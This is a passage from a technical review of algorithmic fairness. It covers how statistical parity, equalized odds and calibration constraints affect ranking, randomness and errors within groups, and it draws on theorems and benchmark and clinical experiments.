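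The proof's main argument is about percentiles. Suppose a blind score satisfied parity and kept the original order in both groups, and consider any one set of features, such as a particular CV.

1. Because the new score keeps the order among women, the CV has the same percentile among women on the new score as on the original one. The same is true among men.
2. Because the new score has the same distribution in both groups, the CV's percentile on it is the same among women as among men.
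3. The CV's percentile on the original score must therefore also be the same among women as among men. If that is true of every CV, the original score already had parity.

The argument depends on the score being blind to gender, so that a CV gets the same score whether it belongs to a woman or a man. Matching by rank gives a woman and a man with the same CV different scores, so the conclusion does not apply to it.

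Divol and Gaucher define order preservation strictly, so giving two people the same score when their original scores differed also counts as a failure. Under a looser definition, giving everyone the same score would be an exception to the theorem, because it satisfies parity and reverses nobody's order. Under the theorem, a rule must therefore reverse the order of some people or erase some of the differences between them.

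The most accurate blind rule for yes-or-no decisions does generally reverse people. Let $\eta(x)$ be the chance that a person with features $x$ has a positive outcome, and let $y$ be the cut-off without parity. The best blind rule under statistical parity accepts a person if

$$\eta(x) \;\ge\; y + \kappa\,\Delta(x), \qquad \Delta(x) \propto \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(A)} - \frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(B)}.$$

$\Delta(x)$ measures how much more typical the features are of group A than of group B, and $\kappa$ is the constant that makes the acceptance rates equal. In effect, the rule estimates each person's group and adjusts the cut-off accordingly. The best blind score for numerical predictions also depends on $\eta(x)$ and $\Delta(x)$, but it has no explicit formula like the one for matching by rank.

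For example, suppose there are as many men as women and the ordinary cut-off is 50 percent. Suppose also that parity requires adjusting each person's cut-off by subtracting their estimated chance of being a woman from their estimated chance of being a man, multiplying the difference by 20 points, and adding the result to the 50 percent.

| Applicant | Chance of doing the job well | Estimated chance of being a man | Cut-off | Decision |
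|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 60% | 90% | 66% | Reject |
| Second woman | 45% | 20% | 38% | Hire |

The first woman is the better candidate and would have been hired without the parity rule. A group-aware rule would apply one cut-off to both women, so an employer using it could not hire the second without also hiring the first.

The problem arises when features reveal group membership only in part, as they do in most real data. If they revealed it perfectly, the blind rule would amount to separate cut-offs and would keep the order within each group. If they revealed nothing about group membership, they would have the same distribution in both groups, and any blind rule would already satisfy parity.

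Divol and Gaucher found two exceptions for yes-or-no decisions. If the parity rule only adds acceptances or only removes them, nobody loses a place while a member of the same group who would originally have been rejected gains one. These exceptions are narrow because the rule raises the cut-off for people who resemble one group and lowers it for people who resemble the other. It therefore moves decisions in only one direction only if nobody happens to fall in one of the affected ranges. Even then, some unfairness may remain. A rule that only adds acceptances may admit a woman with a 42 percent chance of success and pass over one with a 48 percent chance, when both would originally have been rejected.

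Divol and Gaucher show that the best blind rule under parity can also reject a candidate under a lenient standard, when the employer is hiring many people, and accept the same candidate under a strict one, when it is hiring few. Normally, someone rejected under the lenient standard would also be rejected under the strict one, but here $\kappa$ changes along with the standard.

These results cover two groups and exact statistical parity, and they assume that the original blind score ranks people correctly, which it may not. In Dwork and colleagues' example of engineering and finance students, a blind score based mostly on the majority would rank the minority's finance students above its more talented engineers, so changing the order within the minority could be an improvement. But the best blind parity rule changes the order according to how typical of a group someone looks, and there is no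 reason to expect this to fix such mistakes.

### Lotteries under equalized odds

An employer that sets a separate cut-off for each group can achieve equal opportunity by adjusting one cut-off until the groups' true positive rates are equal. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and moving a cut-off changes both rates together. Hardt and colleagues show that when scores predict better in one group than in the other, there may be no useful pair of cut-offs at which both rates match.

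Suppose an employer's cut-off in group B accepts 60 percent of the capable applicants and 20 percent of the others. Scores are more informative in group A, where a cut-off that accepts 20 percent of the incapable applicants would accept 80 percent of the capable ones. No cut-off in A produces 60 and 20 percent. The solution is to use two cut-offs in A and decide by lottery between them:

| Score in group A | Share of A's capable applicants | Share of A's other applicants | Chance of a job |
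|---|---|---|---|
| Above both cut-offs | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Between the cut-offs | 50% | 75% | 20% |
| Below both cut-offs | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The true positive rate is now $50 + 0.2 \times 50 = 60$ percent, and the false positive rate is $5 + 0.2 \times 75 = 20$ percent, as in B.

In this scheme, a higher score never lowers anyone's chance of being chosen. The lottery may still pick a weaker applicant from the middle band over a stronger one, and two applicants with identical records may get different decisions.

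The employer could avoid the lottery by hiring a fixed slice of the middle band. The slice could not come from the top of the band, because too many applicants there are capable and the true positive rate would be too high, so the employer would have to hire people from further down and pass over applicants with higher scores. When scores predict better for one group than the other, as here, equalized odds itself requires either a lottery or this reversed order in the better-predicted group, unless the employer adopts a useless rule such as hiring everyone. An employer that may use group membership never faces this choice under statistical parity or equal opportunity.

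The lottery also leaves group B's applicants with the same chances as before, while capable applicants in A do worse than under an ordinary cut-off with the same false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because poor predictions for one group now make the employer's decisions about every group worse, which gives the employer a reason to collect better information about B. That is a good argument if the employer responds, but until it does, capable applicants in A bear some of the burden.

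*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) likewise calls the results based on randomization discouraging. It reports better performance from "active" approaches, in which the decision-maker gathers more information about some people before deciding.

### Withholding information to keep scores calibrated

Calibration and equalized odds generally conflict, but Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibrated scores can often satisfy one half of equalized odds. This requires making the scores worse for the group with better predictions.

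They measure errors directly from the scores. The false negative rate of a score is the average of one minus the score among people with a positive outcome. A perfect score has a rate of zero, because it gives all of these people a 1.

Suppose that in the better-predicted group, equal numbers of patients have risk scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, all calibrated. The base rate is 0.5, and the false negative rate works out at 0.30. In the other group it is 0.32, and no better model is available. The method of Pleiss and colleagues picks some patients at random in the better-predicted group and replaces their scores with the base rate. If every patient received the base rate, the false negative rate would be 0.50. The share of patients to pick is therefore

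$$\alpha = \frac{0.32 - 0.30}{0.50 - 0.30} = 0.1.$$

One patient in ten, chosen at random, now gets a score of 0.5 regardless of their medical record. The scores are still calibrated, because half of these patients have the condition. But a patient with a true risk of 0.9 may appear less urgent than one with a risk of 0.7.

Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It equalizes the error rates only by making predictions worse for one group, and it puts the whole burden on randomly chosen members of that group. They prove that the first is unavoidable if the scores have to stay calibrated. They leave open whether another method could share the burden more fairly, but note that any such method would make at least as many errors.

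In the example, the hospital could instead give everyone with a risk of 0.9 or 0.7 a score of 0.8, and everyone with a risk of 0.3 or 0.1 a score of 0.2. These scores are also calibrated, and their false negative rate is 0.32. Patients with the same record get the same score, and no patient scores higher than someone at greater risk, although the hospital can no longer tell a risk of 0.9 from one of 0.7. So combining calibration with an equal error rate requires discarding information, but not at random.

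Pleiss and colleagues tested on three datasets whether calibration can be combined with equal error rates. In income data, equalizing false negative rates between women and men was possible but widened the gap in false positive rates and increased errors overall. In data on heart disease in 906 adults, middle-aged people and seniors already had similar weighted sums of the two error rates, so little had to change. With the COMPAS scores, equal false positive rates were impossible, because matching the rate for Black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were less accurate than giving every one of them the group's base rate. The researchers conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that the most useful step in the COMPAS case would be to improve predictions for the group with more errors.

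### Softening the cut-off

Defenders of lotteries can reply that ordinary cut-offs already treat nearly equal people very differently. Using separate cut-offs for each group doesn't add to this problem within a group, since each group still has a single cut-off, just in a different place.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a version of this point for people who can raise their scores by spending time or money, for instance on a course. People close enough to a fixed cut-off do what it takes to reach it, while those slightly further away find it not worthwhile and stay where they are. Two nearly identical people can therefore get opposite decisions, so no fixed cut-off that accepts some people and rejects others can satisfy the Lipschitz condition, however large its constant. The proof assumes that any difference in people's features also shows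 up in their scores.

They propose drawing the cut-off at random from a range. Leaving aside people's efforts to improve their scores, suppose the employer draws it from between 55 and 65, with every value equally likely. The chance of a job then rises steadily from zero at a score of 55 to 100% at 65, so a one-point difference in score never changes it by more than 10 percentage points. In general, spreading the possible cut-offs more widely makes similar people's chances more similar. A linear program can find the most accurate distribution of cut-offs within a chosen limit on how much those chances may differ.

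This smoothing reduced accuracy much more in one dataset than in the other. Zuo and Khalili measured accuracy with the F1 score, which balances wrongful acceptances against wrongful rejections and has a maximum of 1. For 5,000 simulated borrowers based on US credit scores, smoothing cut the largest ratio of difference in treatment to difference in features from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. For 18,692 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, even the mildest smoothing lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587.

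The method can include statistical parity as an extra constraint, with a separate distribution of cut-offs for each group. On the credit data, fixed group cut-offs left a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates and had an F1 score of 0.857. Random cut-offs with the same gap scored 0.818, and narrowing the gap to 5 points reduced this to 0.756. The method can therefore combine parity with gradual treatment of similar people, but on this data doing so made the F1 score much lower.

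Smoothing differs from the lottery that equalized odds can require. In the earlier example, that lottery gives everyone in a wide middle band the same 20 percent chance, and the chance jumps to 100 percent at the upper cut-off. Nearly equal applicants on either side of that cut-off still have very different chances.

Zuo and Khalili's procedure draws a new cut-off for each person, so a weaker applicant may face a lenient cut-off and a stronger applicant a strict one. If the employer instead draws a single cut-off for a whole group, each applicant's chance before the draw stays the same, and no one can lose out to a weaker member of the group, but parity holds only on average over many rounds. In the equalized-odds example, the employer would use the strict cut-off for everyone in A four times out of five and the lenient one otherwise. It would accept 5 percent of A's incapable applicants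 in most rounds and 80 percent in the rest, but never 20 percent, the share it accepts in B.

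## Benchmark experiments on what parity constraints do inside groups

The theorems on group cut-offs and group-blind rules describe the best rule of each kind. Developers use training methods that only approximate the best rule, and researchers can infer little from theory about how those methods affect the members of a group. They have therefore trained models with and without parity constraints on public datasets and compared how people fare under each.

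### Unequal benefits within a group

In 2018, Speicher and colleagues studied how parity constraints affect inequality within groups, and they knew of no earlier study of this. Using the COMPAS records of 5,786 defendants, they trained logistic regressions to predict, from five features, who would commit a crime within two years. They applied a constraint from Zafar and colleagues that was meant to make white and non-white defendants who would not reoffend equally likely to be wrongly rated high-risk. The constraint limits the covariance between race and a measure of how badly the model misclassifies people. Speicher and colleagues first set the limit at the unconstrained model's covariance, then lowered it to zero in steps of 5 percent, training a new model each time.

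As the limit tightened, the inequality index rose almost steadily among white defendants, but total inequality rose only while the limit fell from 80 to 60 percent of its starting value. Over the rest of the range, something must have offset the rise among white defendants, such as a smaller gap between the groups or less inequality among non-white defendants.

The index can rise without the model making more mistakes, because it gives more weight to wrongful rejections than to wrongful acceptances. Suppose a model misjudges 34 of every 100 white defendants, rating 22 too leniently and 12 too harshly. The index is then 0.136. If the constraint changes the split to 17 and 17, the index rises to 0.170 with the same number of errors. Something like this probably happened here, since models trained on these data usually rate white defendants too harshly less often than Black defendants, and one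 way to equalise the rates is to make such errors more common among white defendants. This harms the white defendants affected, but it comes from applying a harsher standard to the whole group, which can be done without changing how the model ranks its members.

A newer and larger comparison gives similar results, though the effects are mostly smaller. In August 2026, Dentcheva and Tian compared a linear classifier without a parity constraint to several constrained versions and to a method of their own. Their method uses coherent risk measures, a tool from finance for giving extra weight to bad outcomes. It adds one penalty when the model's errors are worse than average for one group, and another when they are worse for people with one true outcome than for people with the other. It does not directly limit the gap between groups. They ran every method 100 times on the Adult income data and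 on newer US census data about who has public health insurance.

Every constraint-based method raised the within-group part of the index in every setting, while their own method lowered it by about 3 to 11 percent. These are the averages for the insurance data, where the models learned from Californians and were tested on people from eight states:

| Method | Within-group part, parity by sex | Within-group part, parity by race |
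|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.1453 | 0.1444 |
| Covariance constraint | 0.1456 | 0.1446 |
| Reductions method, equal opportunity | 0.1453 | 0.1450 |
| Dentcheva and Tian's method | 0.1294 | 0.1294 |

The reductions method, which comes up again below, trains a series of classifiers under changing penalties and combines them into a random mixture.

The constraints raised the index by less than half a percent here, but they hardly improved parity. Coverage rates were already very similar across groups, and the ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate across the sexes stayed at about 0.95 with or without a constraint. A constraint that changes few decisions cannot do much harm, so these results provide little evidence about what happens when a constraint has to correct a large disparity.

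The Adult data are a better test because the constraints raised the same ratio there from 0.83 to between 0.93 and 0.95. Dentcheva and Tian call the increases in within-group inequality small. That is true for parity by race, where the reductions method raised it by less than 2 percent, but their figures imply a rise of about 8 percent, from 0.082 to 0.089, when the same method enforced equalized odds between women and men. They give no margin of error for this measure.

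The success of Dentcheva and Tian's own method may owe less to fairness within groups than it seems. A model that is wrong about 29 people in 100, with equally many wrongful acceptances and rejections, has an index of 0.145, the same as the unconstrained classifier on the insurance data. If 17 of the 29 errors were wrongful acceptances and 12 were wrongful rejections, the index would be 0.130, almost exactly what the new method achieved. Such a shift is plausible because fewer than 40 percent of the Californians had public coverage, and ordinary classifiers tend to miss the less common outcome, a tendency the new method penalises. When Dentcheva and Tian varied the strength of the method's two penalties on the insurance data, the penalty on differences between outcomes had a large effect on parity, while the penalty on differences between groups had hardly any.

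### Reversed order

The index cannot detect when a model passes over the stronger of two people in the same group. Kim and colleagues measured this directly in 2023. They trained a model without a parity constraint and used its decisions as the baseline, then trained a second model under statistical parity and counted the people whose decisions changed in the wrong direction. Closing the gap in acceptance rates should add acceptances in the disadvantaged group and remove them in the advantaged one. If some members of the disadvantaged group lose their acceptance while others gain one, the second model has reversed their order.

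The test set from the Adult data had 16,281 people. Without the constraint, a neural network accepted (in this case, predicted a high income for) 8.8 percent of the disadvantaged group and 25.9 percent of the advantaged group. Kim and colleagues compared this network with one trained for parity and with two others that had an additional constraint on order:

| Training | Disadvantaged group: lost / gained | Advantaged group: lost / gained | Acceptance rates |
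|---|---|---|---|
| Parity only | 13 / 350 | 945 / 86 | 15.1%, 17.9% |
| Parity, and each group moves in one direction | 27 / 239 | 1,156 / 31 | 12.7%, 15.5% |
| Parity, and each group moves in the expected direction | 18 / 224 | 1,178 / 28 | 12.6%, 15.3% |

Compared with the first model, 350 members of the disadvantaged group gained an acceptance under parity alone and 13 lost one. In the advantaged group, 86 people gained an acceptance and 945 lost one. In total, 99 people, or 0.6 percent of the test set, moved in the opposite direction from their group as a whole.

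The effect was much larger on other data. The next table shows the percentage of people who moved in the wrong direction, in whichever group this was more common. The second column of each pair shows the results with the added constraint that groups move in the expected direction.

| Data | Linear model: parity only | Linear model: added constraint | Neural network: parity only | Neural network: added constraint |
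|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bank marketing | 1.8 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Law school | 1.4 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| COMPAS | 15.3 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 12.0 |

On COMPAS, about one person in seven in the more affected group moved in the wrong direction, but parity did not require this much disruption. The linear model's gap in acceptance rates fell from 16 points to 2. A rule with access to group membership could have achieved the same reduction by changing only 14 percent of the decisions in the smaller group, which is at most 7 percent of all decisions. Even if every change had been a mistake, accuracy would have fallen by at most 7 points. It actually fell by almost 12, from 75.7 to 64.1 percent. The rest of the drop must come from either the lack of access to group membership or the training method itself.

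Kim and colleagues also trained models to produce scores, requiring the two groups to have nearly the same average score. They compared how each model ranked people within each group with the unconstrained model's ranking, using a measure they call Kendall's tau. Their formula gives the share of pairs that keep their order, so random scores would give 0.5. Under parity alone, the linear model scored 0.85 on Adult, about 0.7 on the bank and law school data, and 0.56 on COMPAS. Taken literally, the COMPAS figure means that the order of defendants within each group was close to random.

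That is hard to reconcile with the same model's AUC, which fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It could hardly have stayed that high if the model had ordered people almost at random within each group while also bringing the groups' average scores close together. Kendall's tau is usually defined as the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. On that definition, 0.56 would mean that 78 percent of pairs kept their order, which fits the AUC much better. On either interpretation, COMPAS had the most reordering of the four datasets.

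### How far an added constraint on order helps

Adding an order constraint to models that produce scores raised Kendall's tau in every comparison. On COMPAS, it rose from 0.56 to 0.72 for the linear model and from 0.56 to 0.62 for the neural network. On Adult, it rose from 0.85 to 0.91 for the linear model and from 0.81 to 0.89 for the neural network. The AUC also rose slightly every time, so the models became somewhat better at ranking people. Their probability estimates did not always improve, and the linear model's estimates on the law school data became clearly worse.

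For yes-or-no decisions, the benefits were less consistent. The constraint removed more than half of the wrong-direction changes on the Adult data but hardly any for the neural network on the bank data. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, and in several cases it rose.

The Adult figures also show a drawback that Kim and colleagues do not discuss. Total acceptances fell from 2,765 under parity alone to 2,343 when each group also had to move in the expected direction. The disadvantaged group received 131 fewer acceptances, and slightly more of its members lost one that the unconstrained model had given them (18 instead of 13). The improvement was entirely in the advantaged group, where fewer people gained an acceptance that the unconstrained model had denied them. A measure of within-group fairness can therefore improve while the parity rule helps the disadvantaged group less.

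A similar problem arises when the aim is equal error rates. On the bank data, the parity constraint reduced the gap between the groups' error rates from 18 to 4 percentage points, but the linear model's overall error rate rose from 9 to 26 percent. Adding a constraint on order reduced the wrong-direction measure from 6.8 to 2.0 percent, but the overall error rate was still 25 percent.

Adding the constraint can also increase the number of reversals. That number is difficult to optimise directly, so Kim and colleagues train their models on a smoother substitute. They found that a model can do better on the substitute than a model trained for parity alone, yet reverse decisions about many more people. A developer who uses the method therefore needs to count the actual reversals afterwards.

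The constraint can be combined with methods that change the training data, such as massaging, which relabels some training cases to bring the groups closer together. On Adult, massaging alone left a gap of 6.9 points between the groups' acceptance rates and moved 0.9 percent of people in the wrong direction. Adding the constraint reduced the gap to 3.7 points and the wrong-direction changes to 0.3 percent, and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point.

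If the law allows decisions to depend on group membership, a developer can instead adjust each group's scores separately, which preserves the order within each group (discussed in the previous section). The method of Kim and colleagues is therefore most useful where the final decision must be group-blind.

### Whether the original order was right

These counts all treat the unconstrained model's ranking as correct. Kim and colleagues assume that past prejudice has not distorted comparisons within groups. They call this assumption "not too absurd", but it is a strong one for some of their data. Suppose two Black defendants behave in the same way, but police patrol one defendant's neighbourhood more heavily. That defendant is more likely to be arrested again, and a model trained on arrests will give people from that neighbourhood higher risk scores. A parity constraint that makes the model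 rely less on neighbourhood may then reverse the order of such pairs, and some of these reversals would correct errors in the original ranking.

The improvements in accuracy are inconclusive because the researchers measured accuracy against the same labels. If those labels are biased within groups, the bias will make a model that reproduces the original order look more accurate.

A neural network trained twice on the same data, starting from different random values, will usually rank some pairs of people differently even without a parity constraint. Kim and colleagues compare each constrained model with a single unconstrained one, so their counts include any changes that would have occurred without the constraint. Comparing two unconstrained models would show how many such changes to expect. This random variation probably matters more for the 0.8 percent found with the network on Adult than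 for the 15 percent found with the linear model on COMPAS.

### Similar people treated differently

*Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness* (Zhou, 2022) makes a more limited claim than Wu and colleagues attribute to it. They present its experiment, mentioned earlier, as a test of the disparate impact remover on the Adult data. On real datasets, Zhou found that improving group parity after removing the sensitive attribute generally reduced individual fairness. The separate finding that individual fairness falls when the groups are far apart came from simulated data, in which Zhou could vary the means and variances of the attributes. This second result is therefore good evidence about the mechanism, but it does not show how much real applicants would lose.

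Zhou also found that deleting the sensitive attribute generally gives the highest individual fairness. This follows from the usual measure, which compares people with their nearest neighbours, because a group-blind rule gives the same score to two people who differ only in that attribute.

For the same reason, the measure is a poor guide to what happens within groups. In the hiring example with twenty applicants, achieving parity by hiring the top four from each group means accepting B's applicants who scored 65 and 50 and rejecting A's applicants with the same scores. A check on nearest neighbours would count these pairs as violations, although nobody in either group loses a job to a weaker member of the same group. The check could make the opposite error with the hair-length rule in the simulation by Lipton and colleagues. That rule rejects experienced short-haired women, but it could still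 pass the check because it treats people with similar experience and similar hair alike.

A more informative test would choose each person's neighbours only from that person's own group and only by attributes relevant to the task. Zhou's introductory example, a university that admits women with a score of 85 and rejects men with the same score, suggests that the concern was instead conflict between groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues illustrate the trade-off similarly in their 2026 survey, with neighbours who get different decisions because each group has its own threshold.

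### Arbitrary choices between equally fair models

Two models can have the same accuracy and the same gap between groups but make different decisions about many individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. If a developer picks one of the models arbitrarily, some people are accepted or rejected because of that arbitrary choice.

As described earlier, Krco and colleagues found that different debiasing methods change decisions for largely different people, and that on the Adult data one method also changed decisions for different people each time it was retrained. The table extends this comparison to all five datasets for two of the five methods they used for statistical parity. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of people whose decision differed from a fixed unconstrained model's in an average run. The second is the percentage whose decision differed in all ten runs.

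| Data | Reductions method | Separate cut-offs for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 18.9 / 0.06 | 8.6 / 8.5 |
| Bank marketing | 9.4 / 0.16 | 3.8 / 2.7 |
| COMPAS | 31.1 / 29.7 | 16.0 / 13.5 |
| Credit default | 18.4 / 0.03 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Dutch census | 27.4 / 0.01 | 18.2 / 17.3 |

On four of the five datasets, the reductions method changed decisions for almost entirely different people from one run to the next. On COMPAS, it changed decisions for nearly the same people every time, so the arbitrariness of a single method depends on the data. Separate cut-offs changed fewer decisions on every dataset and, except on COMPAS, were far more consistent. But a consistent method can still change many decisions. A third method, which adjusts decisions that the model is unsure about, changed decisions for exactly the same people in every run, and on the Dutch data these were 48 percent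 of everyone.

Many of the changes did not help parity. On Adult, more than 37 percent of the reductions method's changes went in the wrong direction, meaning that members of the disadvantaged group lost an acceptance or members of the advantaged group gained one. For a method that transforms the data before training, the figure was over 15 percent. The reductions method changed about 19 percent of all decisions, so roughly 7 percent of people moved in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues found 0.6 percent on the same dataset with a different method, so the share can vary widely between methods. Krco and colleagues caution that such changes may be side effects of keeping the new model accurate.

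The methods also affected different kinds of people. Krco and colleagues took the women on whom two of the methods disagreed and found that a simple linear model could predict very well from their records which method had changed each woman's outcome (AUC 0.95). Marital status, relationship status and education distinguished the two sets of women. For a pair of methods applied to men, the most important features were country of origin and income from capital. But when they retrained the methods, the distinguishing features changed. The methods therefore followed no stable policy, such as favoring married women, that a developer could have examined and defended.

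Krco and colleagues compared every constrained model with a fixed unconstrained one, so they could not measure how much arbitrariness the constraint had added. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* by training many random forests to predict student performance, changing only the seed that determines the random choices made in training. Without a parity constraint, the forests mostly agreed about each student. The researchers then applied methods for reducing the gaps in true and false positive rates to each forest. The gaps shrank and accuracy fell slightly. Predictions remained consistent for about half of the students, but for 20 percent they became comparable to a coin flip, depending on the seed rather than on anything in the student's record.

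The pattern held across several datasets and methods. This is the strongest evidence that the usual ways of imposing parity can make decisions more arbitrary, because the comparison includes the disagreement that existed before parity was imposed.

A constraint can increase arbitrariness even though it rules out some models. Long and colleagues explain why with a simple example. Suppose a model consists of a single cut-off on one feature. Without a constraint, only a cut-off at zero makes the fewest errors. But the groups' true and false positive rates then differ by 0.15 on average, and the constraint allows only 0.1. The developer has to move the cut-off, and two of the permitted positions tie for the fewest errors. Anyone whose value falls between them is accepted or rejected depending on which one the developer picks.

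In this example, nobody's order changes, because each position is a single cut-off on the same feature. A constraint can therefore cause arbitrariness without reversing anyone's order, so the two harms are separate.

Long and colleagues also prove how much models can disagree in the worst case. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 10 percent of people, with the same accuracy in every group. If no two are wrong about the same person, then for every person one model disagrees with the other nine. So equal accuracy across groups does not protect anyone from arbitrariness. The proof does not show that parity causes the arbitrariness, since ten models without equal accuracy could disagree just as much.

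Their remedy is to train many models and average their scores. They prove that the chance of two such averages disagreeing about a person falls exponentially as the number of models grows, and in their experiments, averaging left accuracy and parity about the same. A student would then get the same prediction whichever seeds the developer used. But if the individual models are almost evenly split about a student, the average is still close to the cut-off, so the decision is repeatable but the evidence for it is no stronger.

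*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports a similar increase when the researchers adjusted cut-offs to make a model equally accurate for each group. By contrast, separate cut-offs gave consistent results in the table above, probably because Krco and colleagues applied them to the same underlying model each time. If the model is retrained, people near a cut-off can end up on different sides of it. Separate cut-offs therefore add little randomness of their own, but they do not remove the randomness already in the scores.

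The same paper finds that arbitrariness affects some groups more than others. In a dataset of faces, the share of people who often received conflicting predictions from different models was twice as high among Asian people as in any other racial group. In a test of software that detects toxic comments, the models gave conflicting predictions for 68 percent of the comments that mentioned Muslims. These figures describe models in general, and the paper does not attribute them to parity constraints, but they suggest who would be most affected if a constraint made the conflicts worse.

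### What these experiments leave open

Most of this evidence comes from a few old datasets. Speicher, Kim, Krco, and Dentcheva and Tian all used Adult, which dates from 1996, and three of the four used COMPAS or relied on it for their most striking results. The law school data come from a study published in 1998. Dentcheva and Tian also used newer insurance data, but they showed that these data contained little disparity to correct.

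Results may not be comparable even when studies use a dataset of the same name. The logistic regression of Speicher and colleagues correctly classified 66 percent of COMPAS defendants, while the unconstrained linear model of Kim and colleagues correctly classified 76 percent. A difference that large suggests that the two teams used different features, records or definitions of reoffending. Combining their results into one account of how parity affects defendants would be unwise.

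The outcomes are also open to dispute. COMPAS records whether someone was arrested, which is an imperfect sign of whether they committed a crime. Adult records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so an "acceptance" there is a prediction of high income, and nobody was refused anything because of it. An experiment can show that a constraint reverses 99 such predictions, but that alone doesn't show that anyone was wronged.

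Randomness makes small effects hard to interpret. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) argues that variation between trained models has muddled the conclusions drawn from fairness benchmarks. It recommends combining many models and making no prediction when they disagree too much. Its warning applies to results such as a half-percent difference in an inequality index, measured without a margin of error.

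The experiments also rarely check whether parity holds outside the original data. When Dentcheva and Tian trained models on Californians and tested them in eight states, the racial groups' true positive rates were slightly further apart with the reductions method than with no constraint. With ten groups defined by both sex and race, the ratio of the lowest to the highest rate fell from 0.56 to 0.53. Several of these groups had very few positive training cases. In such a setting, a constraint could cause harm within groups without achieving parity between them.

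Most importantly, each experiment tests particular training methods, and the results differ too much between methods to be attributed to parity in general. A fairer test would compare a constrained model against separate cut-offs for each group that achieve the same parity and accept the same number of people. It would also involve retraining the unconstrained model several times to measure how many decisions change from retraining alone. Long and colleagues included the retraining, and Krco and colleagues included separate cut-offs, but none of these studies did both while holding the number of acceptances fixed.

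## Evidence from clinical prediction and from systems in use

Hospital records have an advantage over most benchmark data because they usually show whether a patient died or was readmitted, regardless of what a model would have predicted. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) used three databases to study how parity penalties affect predictions within each group.

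| Database | Patients | Outcomes predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
| Optum (US insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | Stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care in Boston) | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive care for over three days, for over seven days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

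For each of the 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, they trained neural networks without a penalty and then with six penalties, each at ten strengths. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds each had two penalties, one comparing the groups' average scores and the other comparing their whole distributions of scores.

One of their main measures was the AUC, calculated separately for each group. It compares the ranking of patients within each group with their actual outcomes, whereas Kim and colleagues had to treat an unconstrained model's ranking as correct.

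With few exceptions, the stronger the penalty for violating equal opportunity or equalized odds, the worse the model performed in every group. Scores generally became less well calibrated too. Penalties for violating statistical parity had mixed effects. Some reduced performance as much, some barely reduced it, and a few improved predictions for one group. In the Stanford readmission data, the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69, but only about 45 Black patients in the test data were readmitted within 30 days, so this gain may be due to chance.

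Equalized odds itself explains part of the loss. Pfohl and colleagues aimed for it at every possible cut-off, which requires the same AUC in every group. Without a penalty, the readmission model's AUC ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for patients recorded as "other". Unless the AUC for Black patients rises, equalizing AUC means lowering it to 0.66 for every other group, but it does not require lowering it for Black patients.

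Statistical parity doesn't require any group's AUC to fall. The models could use the patients' recorded demographic details, so the researchers could have matched scores across groups by rank, which keeps the order within each group and therefore its AUC. The losses under statistical parity therefore come from the training method. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with methods that impose parity as a strict constraint.

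### Chest X-rays and newer clinical studies

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in two large collections of X-rays. The models predicted whether an image showed a fracture, a collapsed lung or no disease at all. With a strong enough parity penalty, three training methods closed the gaps in true and false positive rates, but they also lowered AUC and worsened calibration in every group. Weaker penalties did not improve the model for any group either; where the true positive rate rose, so did the false positive rate.

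*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can happen with images. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its training error rates are close to zero in every group and already nearly equal. A penalty based on those errors therefore has almost no errors to shift between groups. The gaps appear only on new images, where the penalty can still shrink them by making the network worse for every group. In tests on photographs of celebrities, existing fairness methods lowered accuracy for both sexes.

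More recent clinical studies show that the loss of performance from enforcing fairness depends heavily on the data. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025), performance fell substantially on data about urinary infections but hardly at all on data about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Most of the measures used a fixed cut-off of 50 percent, so some of the fall may reflect a shift in scores rather than a worse ranking of patients. *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* reports larger losses. Correcting for bias lowered the F1 score by more than 0.15 for cognitive impairment and by as much as 0.26 to 0.36 for well-being.

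The gap between groups can also narrow while both groups do worse. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested three corrections on models that predict which patients will leave opioid addiction treatment early. Adjusting the cut-offs narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients, in one case by improving results for Black patients and worsening them for white patients. In some other cases, the rate rose for both groups.

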